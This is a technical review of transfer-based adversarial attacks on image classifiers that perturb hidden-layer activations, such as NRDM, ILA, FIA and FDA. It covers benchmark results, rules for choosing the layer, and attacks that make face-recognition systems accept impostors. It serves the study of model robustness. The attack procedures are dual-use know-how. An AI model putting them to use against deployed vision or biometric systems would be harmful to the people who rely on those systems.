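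In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) criticise this habit of fixing the number of steps. They argue that an attacker cares about success within the available time, so a comparison should run every attack until its success rate levels off and should equalise running time. In their tests of targeted attacks, one method's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. In another comparison, the ranking of two methods reversed when they were compared by time instead of steps, because one was almost twice as fast. These tests covered only output attacks, but the argument also applies to attacks on hidden layers.

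By this standard, Naseer and colleagues' decision to give NRDM 100 steps looks more reasonable. FIA and NAA look slightly less impressive, because each computes 30 extra gradients before its first step. Suya and colleagues also warn against stopping when the source network is fooled. In their tests, this happened almost at once, long before success on the target levelled off.

### Where hidden-layer objectives stand now

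Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, ran more than 30 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They used ten networks as sources, five of them convolutional, and tested the attacks from each source on the other nine. The perturbation budget was 8, with 100 steps of size 1. The researchers had designed some of the attacks they compared, but none of those in the table below. The table gives the average accuracy of the nine target networks when VGG-19 is the source.

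| Objective | With plain I-FGSM | With the stronger procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (output attack) | 91.2% | 48.3% |
| TAP | 89.8% | 54.6% |
| NRDM | 87.6% | 63.1% |
| NAA | 78.4% | 49.6% |
| FIA | 71.9% | 52.4% |

The stronger procedure adds momentum and, at every step, randomly shifts, resizes and pads the image, adds noise to it and removes patches of the perturbation. All four hidden-layer objectives beat the output attack under plain I-FGSM but lose to it under the stronger procedure. Averaged over the ten sources, NAA leads the output attack by 19 points under plain I-FGSM, while under the stronger procedure the two are nearly level, at 42.6% for NAA and 42.4% for the output attack. There are exceptions among individual sources, such as ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, where TAP reduced accuracy to 27.3%, compared with 33.6% for the output attack.

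Hidden-layer objectives and random transformations both seem to reduce overfitting to the source network, and an attacker who already uses the transformations seems to have little to gain from the objective. In a similar result from Li and colleagues, three output attacks that average gradients over random copies of the image did worse than simple baselines with the same averaging, so the averaging probably explained most of the attacks' success. The FIA paper does not include an output attack that averages over the same 30 masked copies, a baseline that would show how much the hidden layer itself contributes.

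The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses ResNet-50 as the source model, with a budget of 16 and ten steps, and includes newer methods. ViT is a vision transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another instead of using convolutions throughout.

| Attack | Objective | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | output | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| FIA | hidden layer | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
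| DANAA | hidden layer | 86.3% | 69.9% | 23.4% |
| P2FA | hidden layer | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| BFA | hidden layer | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| MEF | output | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS | output | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

FIA's advantage over MI-FGSM is far smaller in this benchmark than in its own paper, and it disappears on ViT. The best hidden-layer methods have improved a great deal since FIA. BFA computes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack, and treats features that support the class separately from those that oppose it. P2FA perturbs the important activations directly, several times, and then searches for pixel changes that reproduce the result. But MEF, which searches for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly, beats both on Inception-v3 and ViT, and OPS does better still. The benchmark equalises the number of steps but not running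 time, so part of the lead of methods that sample many variants may come from doing more computation per step.

On an adversarially trained target, the objective makes little difference. The success rate is 40.6% for MI-FGSM, 41.1% for FIA and 44.6% for BFA. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including errors the network would make on clean images, and plain I-FGSM scores 39.7%. Most of these errors are therefore probably not due to the attacks. Only OPS scores much higher, at 60.9%.

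## Choosing the layer

Apart from TAP, which sums over all layers, the attacks described so far require the attacker to choose a layer. NRDM uses the seventh of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers, and Naseer and colleagues found that adding more layers helped little. When a perturbation has to transfer, attackers usually pick a middle layer, because the earliest and latest layers each have a drawback.

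The first layers respond to colours and edges, which nearly all networks detect, but a small perturbation budget can't change their activations much. A unit in VGG-16's first layer depends on only 27 pixel values, a 3×3 patch in three colours. In the linear approximation, the squared change an attack makes to one unit's activation is at most 27 times the average squared change from random signs. The limits are far higher in deeper layers because units there depend on more pixel values. A unit in the layer that NRDM attacks depends on 40×40 pixels, or 4,800 values, and a unit in the last convolutional layer depends on 196×196 pixels, or about 115,000 values. No attack reaches these limits for all units at once, since neighbouring units share pixels and need different changes.

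An attack can easily change the activations of the last layers, but those activations reflect how one network separates its classes. Another network may separate the same classes differently, so a change that fools the source network may not fool the target.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) start with an image $x'$ produced by an ordinary attack on the network's output, such as I-FGSM. This image transfers better than random noise, so the direction of its perturbation is a reasonable guide. The budget prevents the attacker from changing the pixels further in that direction, but it may still allow a much larger change at a hidden layer.

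The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) therefore records how far the first attack displaced the activations of layer $k$, and looks for a new image $x''$ whose displacement extends as far as possible in the same direction:

$$\max_{x''}\ \big(F_k(x'')-F_k(x)\big)\cdot\Delta',\qquad \Delta'=F_k(x')-F_k(x).$$

The optimisation restarts from the clean image, with the usual sign steps and clamps. The weights on the activations are the fixed numbers $\Delta'$, so the gradient is $J(x'')^{\top}\Delta'$. Unlike the gradient of a distance, it does not shrink to zero at the clean image, so the optimisation needs no noise. If the layer is close to linear and $\delta'$ is the first attack's perturbation, then $\Delta'\approx J\delta'$ and the gradient at the clean image is about $M\delta'$. The inner product of $M\delta'$ with $\delta'$ is $\|J\delta'\|_2^2$, so $M\delta'$ cannot be zero unless the first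 attack did not change the layer's activations.

For a linear layer, the best perturbation is the corner $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(M\delta')$, which is the result of one round of the sign power method starting from the first attack's perturbation. Further rounds could increase the feature distance, but they might also move the perturbation away from the direction that fooled the source network.

In the two-pixel network, suppose the budget is 0.1 and the first attack ends at $(0.1,\,0.02)$. The activations have changed by 0.12 and 0.18, so the gradient of the projection is $(0.48,-0.06)$. ILA reverses the change to the second pixel and moves to $(0.1,-0.1)$, which raises the squared distance from 0.047 to 0.09. But if the first attack ends at the poor corner $(0.1,\,0.1)$, the gradient is $(0.4,\,0.1)$ and ILA returns to that corner.

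Huang and colleagues also tried a flexible version that rewards the length of the displacement and its agreement with the guide separately. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the target networks' accuracy by about one more percentage point, but the best balance between the two terms differed across targets. At the clean image the displacement is zero, so its agreement with the guide is undefined and its length has no gradient. This version therefore needs a different starting point.

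### The disturbance curve

An attacker could find the best layer by trying each one on the target network, but this requires access to the target. Huang and colleagues offer a rule that uses only the source. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer $l$, which gives an image $x''_l$, and then measures at every layer $m$ how much further this image moved the activations than the first attack did:

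$$\frac{\|F_m(x''_l)-F_m(x)\|_2}{\|F_m(x')-F_m(x)\|_2}.$$

Plotting this ratio against $m$ gives one disturbance curve per candidate layer. A peak means that the first attack could have changed that layer's output more. In the last layers, I-FGSM has usually left no room for a larger change, so the peaks disappear. The rule is to choose the latest layer whose curve has a peak. For ResNet18, a network with four groups of residual blocks, this is the output of the third group.

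The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks on images with perturbations computed from that layer, with a budget of 0.015 (about 4 out of 255). The output attacks ran for 20 steps. ILA ran for 10 steps, after 10 steps of the output attack that guided it.

| Network | I-FGSM | ILA, guided by I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | ILA, guided by MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (source) | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
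| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILA fooled the source network, ResNet18, less often than I-FGSM did, but it fooled the other three networks far more often. ILA's steps were three times as large, but step size does not explain the gap, since larger steps did not improve I-FGSM's results on those three networks. The best layer for fooling ResNet18 itself was a later one, the output of the fourth group, where ILA reduced its accuracy to 1.8%.

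The rule picked the best layer for all three targets when the source was ResNet18 or SENet18. When the source was GoogLeNet, it picked the tenth of thirteen candidate layers, although the fourth was better. The difference was at most 1.3 percentage points, so a wide range of layers may work almost equally well. The best layer also depends on the guide. With FGSM as the guide, ILA at ResNet18's final linear layer came within 1.3 points of the best result on every target. An attacker should therefore draw the curves again after changing the guide.

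ILA also improved two stronger attacks on ImageNet. With Inception-v3 as the source, it lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7% under the random resizing and padding attack, and from 21.5% to 16.3% under TAP. In these tests ILA used an early layer, the last ordinary convolution before the network's Inception modules.

ILA looks less impressive in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its perturbations, computed on ResNet-50, fooled VGG-16 in 68.7% of cases, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM, but fooled Inception-v3 in 33.4%, compared with 37.4% for MI-FGSM.

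### Using the whole path of the first attack

ILA takes its direction from the first attack's last image and ignores the images along the way. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use them all. At each step $t$ of the first attack they record the displacement $\Delta_t$ of the layer and the cross-entropy loss $\ell_t$. They then fit a linear map from displacement to loss,

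$$\min_w\ \sum_t\big(w\cdot\Delta_t-\ell_t\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2,$$

and maximise $(F_k(x'')-F_k(x))\cdot w$. The attack thus looks for the change in the layer that the map predicts will raise the loss most.

A layer has far more activations than an attack has steps, so many maps fit the data equally well, and the penalty $\lambda$ determines which one is chosen. As $\lambda$ grows, $w$ approaches a multiple of $\sum_t\ell_t\Delta_t$, the sum of the displacements weighted by their losses. The multiple does not affect a sign step. If the sum contains only one displacement, the method is exactly ILA.

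This average, which corresponds to an infinite penalty, works almost as well as regression with the best finite penalty. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the mean success rate on four target networks was 79.38% with an infinite penalty and 79.55% with the best finite one. ILA reached 77.49% and I-FGSM 43.11%. The regression itself therefore adds little, and combining several directions contributes more.

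The next table gives average success rates on ten ImageNet networks, with ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 0.03.

| First attack | Alone | With ILA | With the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| PGD | 29.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.9% | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 42.9% | 62.9% | 64.2% |

Momentum improves an attack used alone but makes it a worse guide for ILA, as in the CIFAR-10 results above. ILA worked best when guided by about ten steps of I-FGSM. More steps made it less effective, probably because later steps fit the source network more closely.

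Li and colleagues also tested both methods at different layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The two methods did best at the same layer, and even at their worst layers they beat the first attack alone. For attacks that begin with a useful direction, working at some hidden layer seems to matter more than finding the best one.

### Why some layers transfer better

Huang and colleagues explain why one layer works best by two effects that favour later layers and one that eventually works against them. The first effect is that I-FGSM comes closer to the best transfer direction with depth. They define this direction for an image as the perturbation within the budget that fools the most networks from a large collection, and they estimated it with a perturbation that targets all four CIFAR-10 networks at once. The angle between the displacements caused by this perturbation and by I-FGSM shrank from layer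 to layer.

The decision boundary, which separates the activations of one class from those of the others, also becomes flatter in later layers. Maximising a projection approximates this boundary as a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. For the source network, this approximation is better when fewer ReLUs lie between the layer and the class scores, and it is exact at the last layer.

The attacker wants to cross a boundary shared across networks, which Huang and colleagues picture as the majority vote of many networks. They suggest that the source network's own boundary is flatter than this shared one near the output, so a perturbation fitted to the source network's boundary there transfers worse.

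They tested the first effect by guiding ILA with the perturbation aimed at all four networks. Transfer improved a lot at early layers and little at late ones, as the explanation predicts. Some improvement was certain because the new guide used the target networks' gradients, so the difference between early and late layers is more useful evidence than the improvement itself.

One experiment tested the effect of excessive flatness by inserting three linear layers before the last layer of ResNet18, either with activation functions after them or without. ILA's performance fell less steeply towards the output in the version with activation functions.

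This result fits the explanation but supports it only weakly. Without activation functions, the added layers and the last layer together amount to a single linear layer, so anything that makes the last layer transfer badly could affect all of them. Activation functions also change what the network learns, including how specific its late features are to each class, and the test doesn't separate this effect from that of flatness. The researchers also didn't measure how flat the shared boundary is. Finally, the explanation doesn't easily account for the good results at the final layer with FGSM as the guide, unless FGSM is such a poor guide at earlier layers that the better direction at the final layer outweighs the loss from flatness.

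### Class separability

A different explanation is based on how well a layer separates the classes. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) studied targeted attacks, which try to make the target network choose a particular wrong class. Like Sabour and colleagues, they reduced the Euclidean distance between a layer's activations and those of a guide image, but they used ten sign steps with momentum. They picked a class at random and, from a small set of images of that class, chose as the guide the one whose activations were furthest from those of the clean image.

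On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.07, the best layer of DenseNet-121 was at the end of its fourth and last dense block, just before the classifier. Attacking that layer made ResNet-50 classify 75.1% of images as the intended class, compared with 42.5% for a targeted version of MI-FGSM. The best layer of VGG-19 was the ninth of its sixteen convolutional layers, where the rate was 55.6%, compared with 37.7% for MI-FGSM. The same layers worked well when the target network changed, so an attacker can find a good layer by testing on a network of their own.

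The measure of separability compared the average angle between the activations of two images from the same class with the average angle for two images from different classes. A layer separates the classes well if the second angle is much larger. DenseNet-121 separated the CIFAR-10 classes only in its late layers, while VGG-19 separated them earlier. This roughly matches the layers where the attacks worked, though the layer with the largest difference in angles was not always the best one to attack.

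Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues then tried to use the measurements to choose a layer in advance, as they report in the paper's *Supplemental Material*. They trained networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and looked for layers with well-separated classes. Among these, they preferred layers where the attack moved the images far along the two directions in which clean images vary most, but did not change the pixels much overall. Using the MobileNetV2 layer chosen this way, the attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 83.8% of images, compared with 67.5% for MI-FGSM. They did not try all the other layers, so this one may not be the best.

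On ImageNet, no layer of DenseNet-121 separated the classes well, and the attack rarely produced the intended class. When applied at the end of the second dense block, it still made ResNet-50 misclassify 80.6% of images, compared with 47.8% for MI-FGSM. Moving the activations towards those of a single image of another class evidently did not bring them into a region that ResNet-50 also assigns to that class.

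Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the single image with a model of the whole class. They trained a small network for each layer and class to estimate the probability that the layer's activations come from that class. Their Feature Distribution Attack raises this probability for the intended class. A stronger version also rewards distance from the clean activations. The attack is unrelated to the Feature Disruptive Attack, which is also abbreviated FDA.

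The change made targeted attacks on ImageNet much more successful. With a budget of 16 and DenseNet-121 as the source, ResNet-50 classified 18.1% of images as the intended class, or 30.9% with the distance term, compared with 2.2% for MI-FGSM. The best layers to attack were the end of the third dense block in DenseNet-121, the twelfth of sixteen blocks in ResNet-50 and the fourteenth of sixteen convolutional layers in VGG-19. Attacks on earlier layers also caused many errors, but produced the intended class less often.

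For untargeted attacks from DenseNet-121, the distance term alone was the best objective by a small margin. That term is NRDM's objective apart from a constant factor, so modelling the classes seems to matter mainly for targeted attacks.

The researchers used the small networks to measure separability a second way. They perturbed an image in tiny steps and counted the steps until the small network was more than 99.9% confident of a given class. Separability was the average count for other classes minus the average for the image's own class. By this measure, DenseNet-121 separated the classes best and VGG-19 worst, and their success as sources followed the same order. VGG-19's targeted success rate was 2.3%, whereas Naseer and colleagues found VGG networks especially good sources for untargeted attacks. Separability may therefore explain targeted transfer better than transfer in general.

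Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the best layer marks a transition from features that suit the task to features that suit one network. As evidence, they compared the small networks' estimates for ten classes with the source network's own output. Agreement was low up to the best layer and rose sharply after it. This is a correlation in three networks, and the attack uses the same small networks that they used to measure the transition.

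### Textures that networks share

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, use more visual evidence to argue for choosing a middle layer. They generated the images that most strongly activate individual filters at different depths in several networks. Early filters responded to colours and edges, middle filters to textures, and late filters to objects. The textures looked alike across networks, even those trained on different data or for different tasks.

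Like NRDM, their attack maximises the squared Euclidean distance at one middle layer, but it does so by training a generator, a second network that takes an image and produces a perturbed version. The attacker then clamps this version to the budget. Training is slow, but each new image then needs only one pass through the generator instead of a series of sign steps. In their experiments, generators trained against early layers needed a larger budget to work.

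For VGG-16, they chose the eighth of thirteen convolutional layers, directly after NRDM's. With a perturbation budget of 10, their generators changed the predictions of other networks in 86.8% of cases, averaged over five source networks. Two kinds of generator trained on class scores, CDA and GAP, reached 76.5% and 73.5%. Perturbations from their own generators contained repeated patterns that resembled the textures that most strongly activate the most disturbed filters, and these filters looked similar in VGG-16 and SqueezeNet. This supports the idea of shared textures, although the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

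Like Inkawhich and colleagues, they found that the best layer did not depend on the target. It does depend on the training data and on the objective, as the results for DenseNet-121 show:

| Attack | Training data | Best layer of DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ILA, guided by I-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | just after the third dense block |
| Towards a guide image | CIFAR-10 | end of the fourth dense block |
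| Towards a guide image | ImageNet | end of the second dense block |
| Feature Distribution Attack | ImageNet | end of the third dense block |

"The middle" therefore covers a large part of the network, and an attacker who uses a published layer for a new objective should also test a few others.

### Newer networks and transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks designed before 2020. Nakka and Alahi (*NAT*, 2025) tested the generators on 41 ImageNet networks, including ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. All the generators used VGG-16 as the source, with a budget of 10, and those with a hidden-layer objective used the layer that Nakka and Salzmann had chosen. The table gives fooling rates.

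| Generator's objective | 16 convolutional networks | ConvNeXt | 7 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores (GAP) | 59.2% | 44.3% | 16.0% |
| Class scores (CDA) | 60.9% | 48.4% | 17.9% |
| Middle layer, Euclidean distance | 71.5% | 46.1% | 15.5% |
| Middle layer, cosine similarity | 64.8% | 51.3% | 18.9% |
| One channel of the middle layer | 84.0% | 70.9% | 25.0% |

Attacking the middle layer has a clear advantage on the older convolutional networks, but this advantage largely disappears on ConvNeXt and the transformers unless the attack targets a single channel.

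Nakka and Alahi found that the Euclidean objective strongly disturbed only one of the layer's 512 channels and left about 83% of them almost unchanged. The disturbed channels responded to similar circular textures, so the perturbation looked nearly the same whatever the image. Nakka and Alahi instead trained a separate generator for each channel and kept the generators that transferred best. They selected these on DenseNet121, which is also one of the 16 convolutional targets, so the average over those targets slightly favours their method. The gain on the other groups does not have this bias and suggests that the choice of channels within a layer can matter as much as the choice of layer.

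The experiment used no other layer, because training hundreds of generators takes a lot of compute. It therefore does not show which layer of a recent convolutional network would make the best source. TAP's good results with ConvNeXt-B as the source do not show this either, since TAP uses all layers together.

Success rates on transformers can be higher in other settings. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Nakka and Salzmann's generator fooled the vision transformer ViT in 53.5% of cases and Swin, another transformer, in 94.1%. The class-score generator CDA reached 38.3% and 68.7%. This benchmark allows a budget of 16 instead of 10 and normally uses ResNet-50 as the source, and either difference could explain much of the higher rates. Using a transformer's own features is not clearly better. DSVA, a generator trained on the features of two self-supervised transformers, fooled ViT in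 56.3% of cases but Swin in only 53.1%.

In the same benchmark, ILA scored 12.8% on ViT, against 14.5% for MI-FGSM, but did slightly better than MI-FGSM on Swin. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) attributes such weak transfer to attacks being built around the feature hierarchies of convolutional networks. Its own method searches the latent space of an image generator. With ResNet-50 as the source, it fooled ViT in 71.3% of cases, 21.8 points more than BFA, a hidden-layer attack that was the best of the earlier methods in that comparison. BFA's result suggests that the hidden layers of a convolutional network contain something that transfers to transformers.

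When the attacker has full access to a transformer, the last layer can be the best choice. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) perturbed images to change the features of DINOv2, a transformer that supplies features for other tasks, and measured the damage to classification and segmentation. Attacks on the last layer did the most damage, and attacks on the middle layers did the least. The classification and segmentation modules took the last layer's output directly as input, and the perturbation did not have to transfer to another encoder. Similarly, ILA on ResNet18 fooled the source model best when it targeted a later layer than the one that gave the best transfer.

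## What the attacks show about internal representations

Researchers also use these attacks to study how closely a layer's activations depend on what a person sees in the image. Sabour and colleagues designed their guide-image attack mainly for this purpose. They pointed out that copying the activations of one particular photograph is much harder than changing a label. Changing a label may be easy because each class covers a large region of activation space, and the image only has to leave the region of its own class.

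### How far a representation can move

Sabour and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers (C1 to C5) followed by fully connected ones. They usually targeted FC7, the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 activations. For each of 100 random pairs of photographs, a source and a guide, they changed each pixel value of the source by at most 10 out of 255. They chose the changes with L-BFGS-B, not sign steps, to bring the source's FC7 activations as close as possible to the guide's. Caffenet never predicted the source's class for the changed images, and it predicted the guide's class in 95% of cases. Other networks predicted the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

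The perturbations reproduced the guide image's representation only in the network used for the attack. Other networks misclassified 54% of the perturbed images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

The researchers also measured distances for more than 20,000 pairs, because a matching label does not prove that the whole layer has moved. They divided the perturbed image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide, so 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect copy. Even with a budget of 5, the ratio stayed above 0.8 for only 0.1% of pairs. With a budget of 10, it averaged 0.12. The perturbed images also moved far from their sources. Only 8% were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

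The perturbed images had nearly the same neighbours as their guides. In 71% of pairs, the three training images closest to the perturbed image in FC7 were also the three closest to the guide, and in 95% at least two were the same. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%.

The researchers then tested whether the copied activations were typical of natural images. They fitted a Gaussian model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours to describe how natural images vary around the guide. The perturbed image fitted this model well compared with the guide's other neighbours. A second test, based on the directions from each point to the 15 reference images, gave a similar result. Images from an output attack did not fit the same kind of model around their own nearest neighbours.

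These tests are not fully independent of the attack. Both are centred on the guide, and the attack minimises the distance to the guide, so a close copy should score well even if the small remaining difference points in an unnatural direction. A single sign step towards the guide produced activations that fitted the model less well.

Sabour and colleagues also measured how the change builds up through the network. They divided the number of units active for both the source and the perturbed image by the number active for at least one of them.

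| Layer | Attack with a guide image | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 78% | 94% |
| C3 | 60% | 85% |
| C5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the share of active units changed by at most two percentage points, so the attack switched many units off and a similar number on. It left most of the first layer's pattern of active units intact but very little of FC7's.

This kind of attack has a practical use against face recognition systems, many of which compare a photograph's activations with a stored average for each person and accept a match if the distance is below a threshold. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked two such systems with gradient steps, each scaled so that the most sensitive pixel value moved by one grey level and the others by less. Using photographs of 12 people, they made both systems accept each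 person as any of about 2,600 others. Against the complete classifier built on the same network, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time, and the perturbations were usually more visible.

They concluded that systems that compare activations are easier to attack than the classifier, but fooling the classifier was also a harder task. The comparison systems' thresholds let through one impostor comparison in 1,000, so an unaltered photograph already matches two or three of the 2,622 stored people by chance. To fool the classifier, an image has to score higher for the chosen person than for all the others.

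Some representations were harder to copy. For handwritten characters and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow perturbations large enough that traces of the guide became visible. The attack on FC7 also often failed after Caffenet was fine-tuned on photographic styles, although an attack on its class scores still worked. Sabour and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning had distorted FC7, so that Euclidean distance there no longer measured similarity well.

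### Linearity and random weights

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained output attacks by the near-linearity of networks. To test whether this also explains their own attack, Sabour and colleagues used the Jacobian to replace the layer with its linear approximation at the source image. They found the best perturbation for this approximation and ran it through the real network. The distance to the guide never fell below about 80% of its original value, whereas the ordinary attack reduced it to 12% at FC7 with a budget of 10.

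The result shows that a single set of pixel sensitivities, measured at the source image, cannot explain the attacks. The network could still be nearly linear over shorter distances, because an iterative attack can cover a long distance in many short, nearly linear stretches.

They also ran the attack on two untrained versions of Caffenet. One had ordinary random weights, and the other had random weights adjusted to be orthonormal, which keeps a layer from stretching some directions much more than others. The table gives the average ratio of distances at FC7.

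| Budget | Trained | Orthonormal random | Plain random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The orthonormal network was as easy to manipulate as the trained one, although it had learned nothing from photographs. At least part of the sensitivity must therefore come from the architecture. This agrees with the proof by Daniely and Mehalel that small perturbations can change the output of random convolutional networks.

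The number of activations may be one architectural factor. Caffenet's input has 154,587 pixel values, about 38 for each activation in FC7, so the attacker has many ways to produce the same activations. But this can't be the whole explanation. With a budget of 10, the ratio for the trained network was 0.66 both at the output of the second convolution, which has 186,624 activations, and at the pooled and normalised version of that output, which has only 43,264. The attack came closer to the guide at the third convolution, even though that layer has 64,896 activations, more than the pooled layer.

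Training did matter in the early layers. At the second convolution, the ratio for a budget of 10 was 0.66 in the trained network, 0.78 in the network with orthonormal weights and 0.81 in the one with plain random weights.

The ratio is also relative to the distance between the two clean images' activations. If an untrained network gives all photographs similar activations, that distance is small, and the same ratio means a smaller movement. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer untrained layers, but not that training leaves the absolute size of the movement unchanged.

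### What inversion shows about attacked images

Feature inversion, a method developed by Mahendran and Vedaldi, is meant to show in a picture what kind of information has changed, which a distance doesn't reveal. It records a layer's activations for an image, then optimises a new image until its activations match them. An extra term in the optimisation favours natural-looking images.

Sabour and colleagues inverted the activations of their perturbed images at several depths. The lower layers gave pictures resembling the source, and the higher layers gave pictures resembling the guide. The change nearly always began at the layer the attack had targeted.

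By contrast, output attacks changed the predicted class but still seemed to leave most of the original scene in the activations. When Ganeshan and colleagues inverted a late layer of Inception-v3 for an image that PGD had altered, the picture looked much like the inversion of the clean image. They saw the same at successive layers of VGG-16, using a version of PGD that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

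Images reconstructed by inverting a layer's activations should be interpreted with some caution, because many images can produce nearly the same activations. Inversion and the guide-image attack both search for an image that produces given activations, but inversion favors natural-looking images, while the attack requires one close to the source. This extra criterion determines which of the possible images the researcher sees. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) notes that earlier inversion methods typically relied on a preference for natural images or on a separately trained network.

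The early layers of a network can be largely invertible and yet unstable under attack. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) suggests that these findings are compatible because adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. On this view, activations identify a scene fairly well as long as the image is natural, and an attack makes it unnatural.

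### Disrupting every layer

Ganeshan and colleagues designed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to remove the information that PGD leaves behind. At each position in a layer, they compute the mean of the clean activations across channels. Activations above this mean form one group and those below it form another. If $b_{\text{high}}$ and $b_{\text{low}}$ are the values of the two groups for the perturbed image, the attack maximises the sum over all layers of

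$$L_k=\log\|b_{\text{low}}\|_2-\log\|b_{\text{high}}\|_2.$$

The groups stay fixed during the attack. Ganeshan and colleagues assume that strong activations support the current prediction and weak ones do not, though they acknowledge that this is an approximation. They tried other thresholds, including the median, and found that the mean across channels worked best.

The logarithms stop layers with large activations from dominating the sum. Doubling every activation in a layer adds $\log 2$ to both terms, and the two additions cancel. FDA therefore does not need the rescaling that TAP uses when it adds up distances from several layers.

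In general, the gradient is not zero at the clean image, so the attack can start without noise. In the two-pixel network from earlier, suppose the activations 1.0 and 0.5 are two channels at one position. Their mean is 0.75, so the attack raises the second relative to the first. The gradient at the clean image is $(3,-3)$, and with a budget of 0.1 the attack moves directly to the corner $(0.1,-0.1)$, where the activations are 1.0 and 0.8. Units that are exactly zero receive no weight, so at first the attack strengthens only units that are already weakly active.

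Ganeshan and colleagues compared the attacks using a budget of 8 and ten steps of size 1. The table gives the average cosine distance between clean and perturbed activations in the last hidden layer before the class scores.

| Network | PGD | PGD, least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

FDA changed ResNet-152's last hidden layer far more than PGD did, but on Inception-v3 the difference was small. The comparison includes neither random noise nor pairs of unrelated photographs, which would have shown how large a distance of 0.5 or 0.8 is.

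A test with image captions measures more directly how much usable information remains. Show-and-Tell, a network that writes a sentence about a photograph, uses an image encoder that began as an ImageNet-trained Inception-v3 and then received two million more training steps. Ganeshan and colleagues computed perturbations only on the original Inception-v3. CIDEr measures how well a caption agrees with human-written captions, and SPICE focuses on whether it mentions the right content.

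| Input to the captioning network | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.2 | 18.1 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.2 | 10.0 |
| FDA | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| White noise instead of an image | 2.8 | 1.0 |

PGD and FDA produced similar cosine distances in the same Inception-v3 (0.51 and 0.55). Yet the captions kept nearly half of their CIDEr score after PGD, while after FDA they were almost as bad as captions for pure noise. The distance in a single layer is therefore a poor measure of how much information the network can still use.

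The gap between FDA and PGD remained when the attacks had full access to the captioning network. PGD reduced CIDEr from 94.9 to 31.7, FDA reduced it to 4.1, and an attack designed for captioning networks reduced it to 10.8. FDA's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from its perturbations better surviving the encoder's further training.

Similarly, style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, still worked on images altered by PGD but not on those altered by FDA. These examples are visual, with no scores, so they add only modest support.

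### Traces of the true class in the middle layers

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured, without captions or inversion, what remains after an output attack on CIFAR-10 networks. For each class and each residual block, they averaged the activations of the training images to get a class centre. They then used cosine similarity to compare a test image's activations with all the centres.

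Clean images became more similar to the centre of their own class as they passed through the network. Images altered by Auto-PGD became less similar to the centre of their own class and more similar to that of a wrong class. The attack used a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.2% to 4.9%.

Sun and colleagues could still recover many of the correct classes from the middle of the network. They first used the similarities to detect attacked images, then classified each detected image by a vote among the second, third and fourth blocks. Accuracy on attacked images was 46.1%, and 44.2% on a second network, ResNet-20. These figures don't measure the middle layers alone, because some attacked images were not detected and went to the ordinary classifier. But on ResNet-20, each of the three blocks by itself correctly classified more than 35% of all attacked images.

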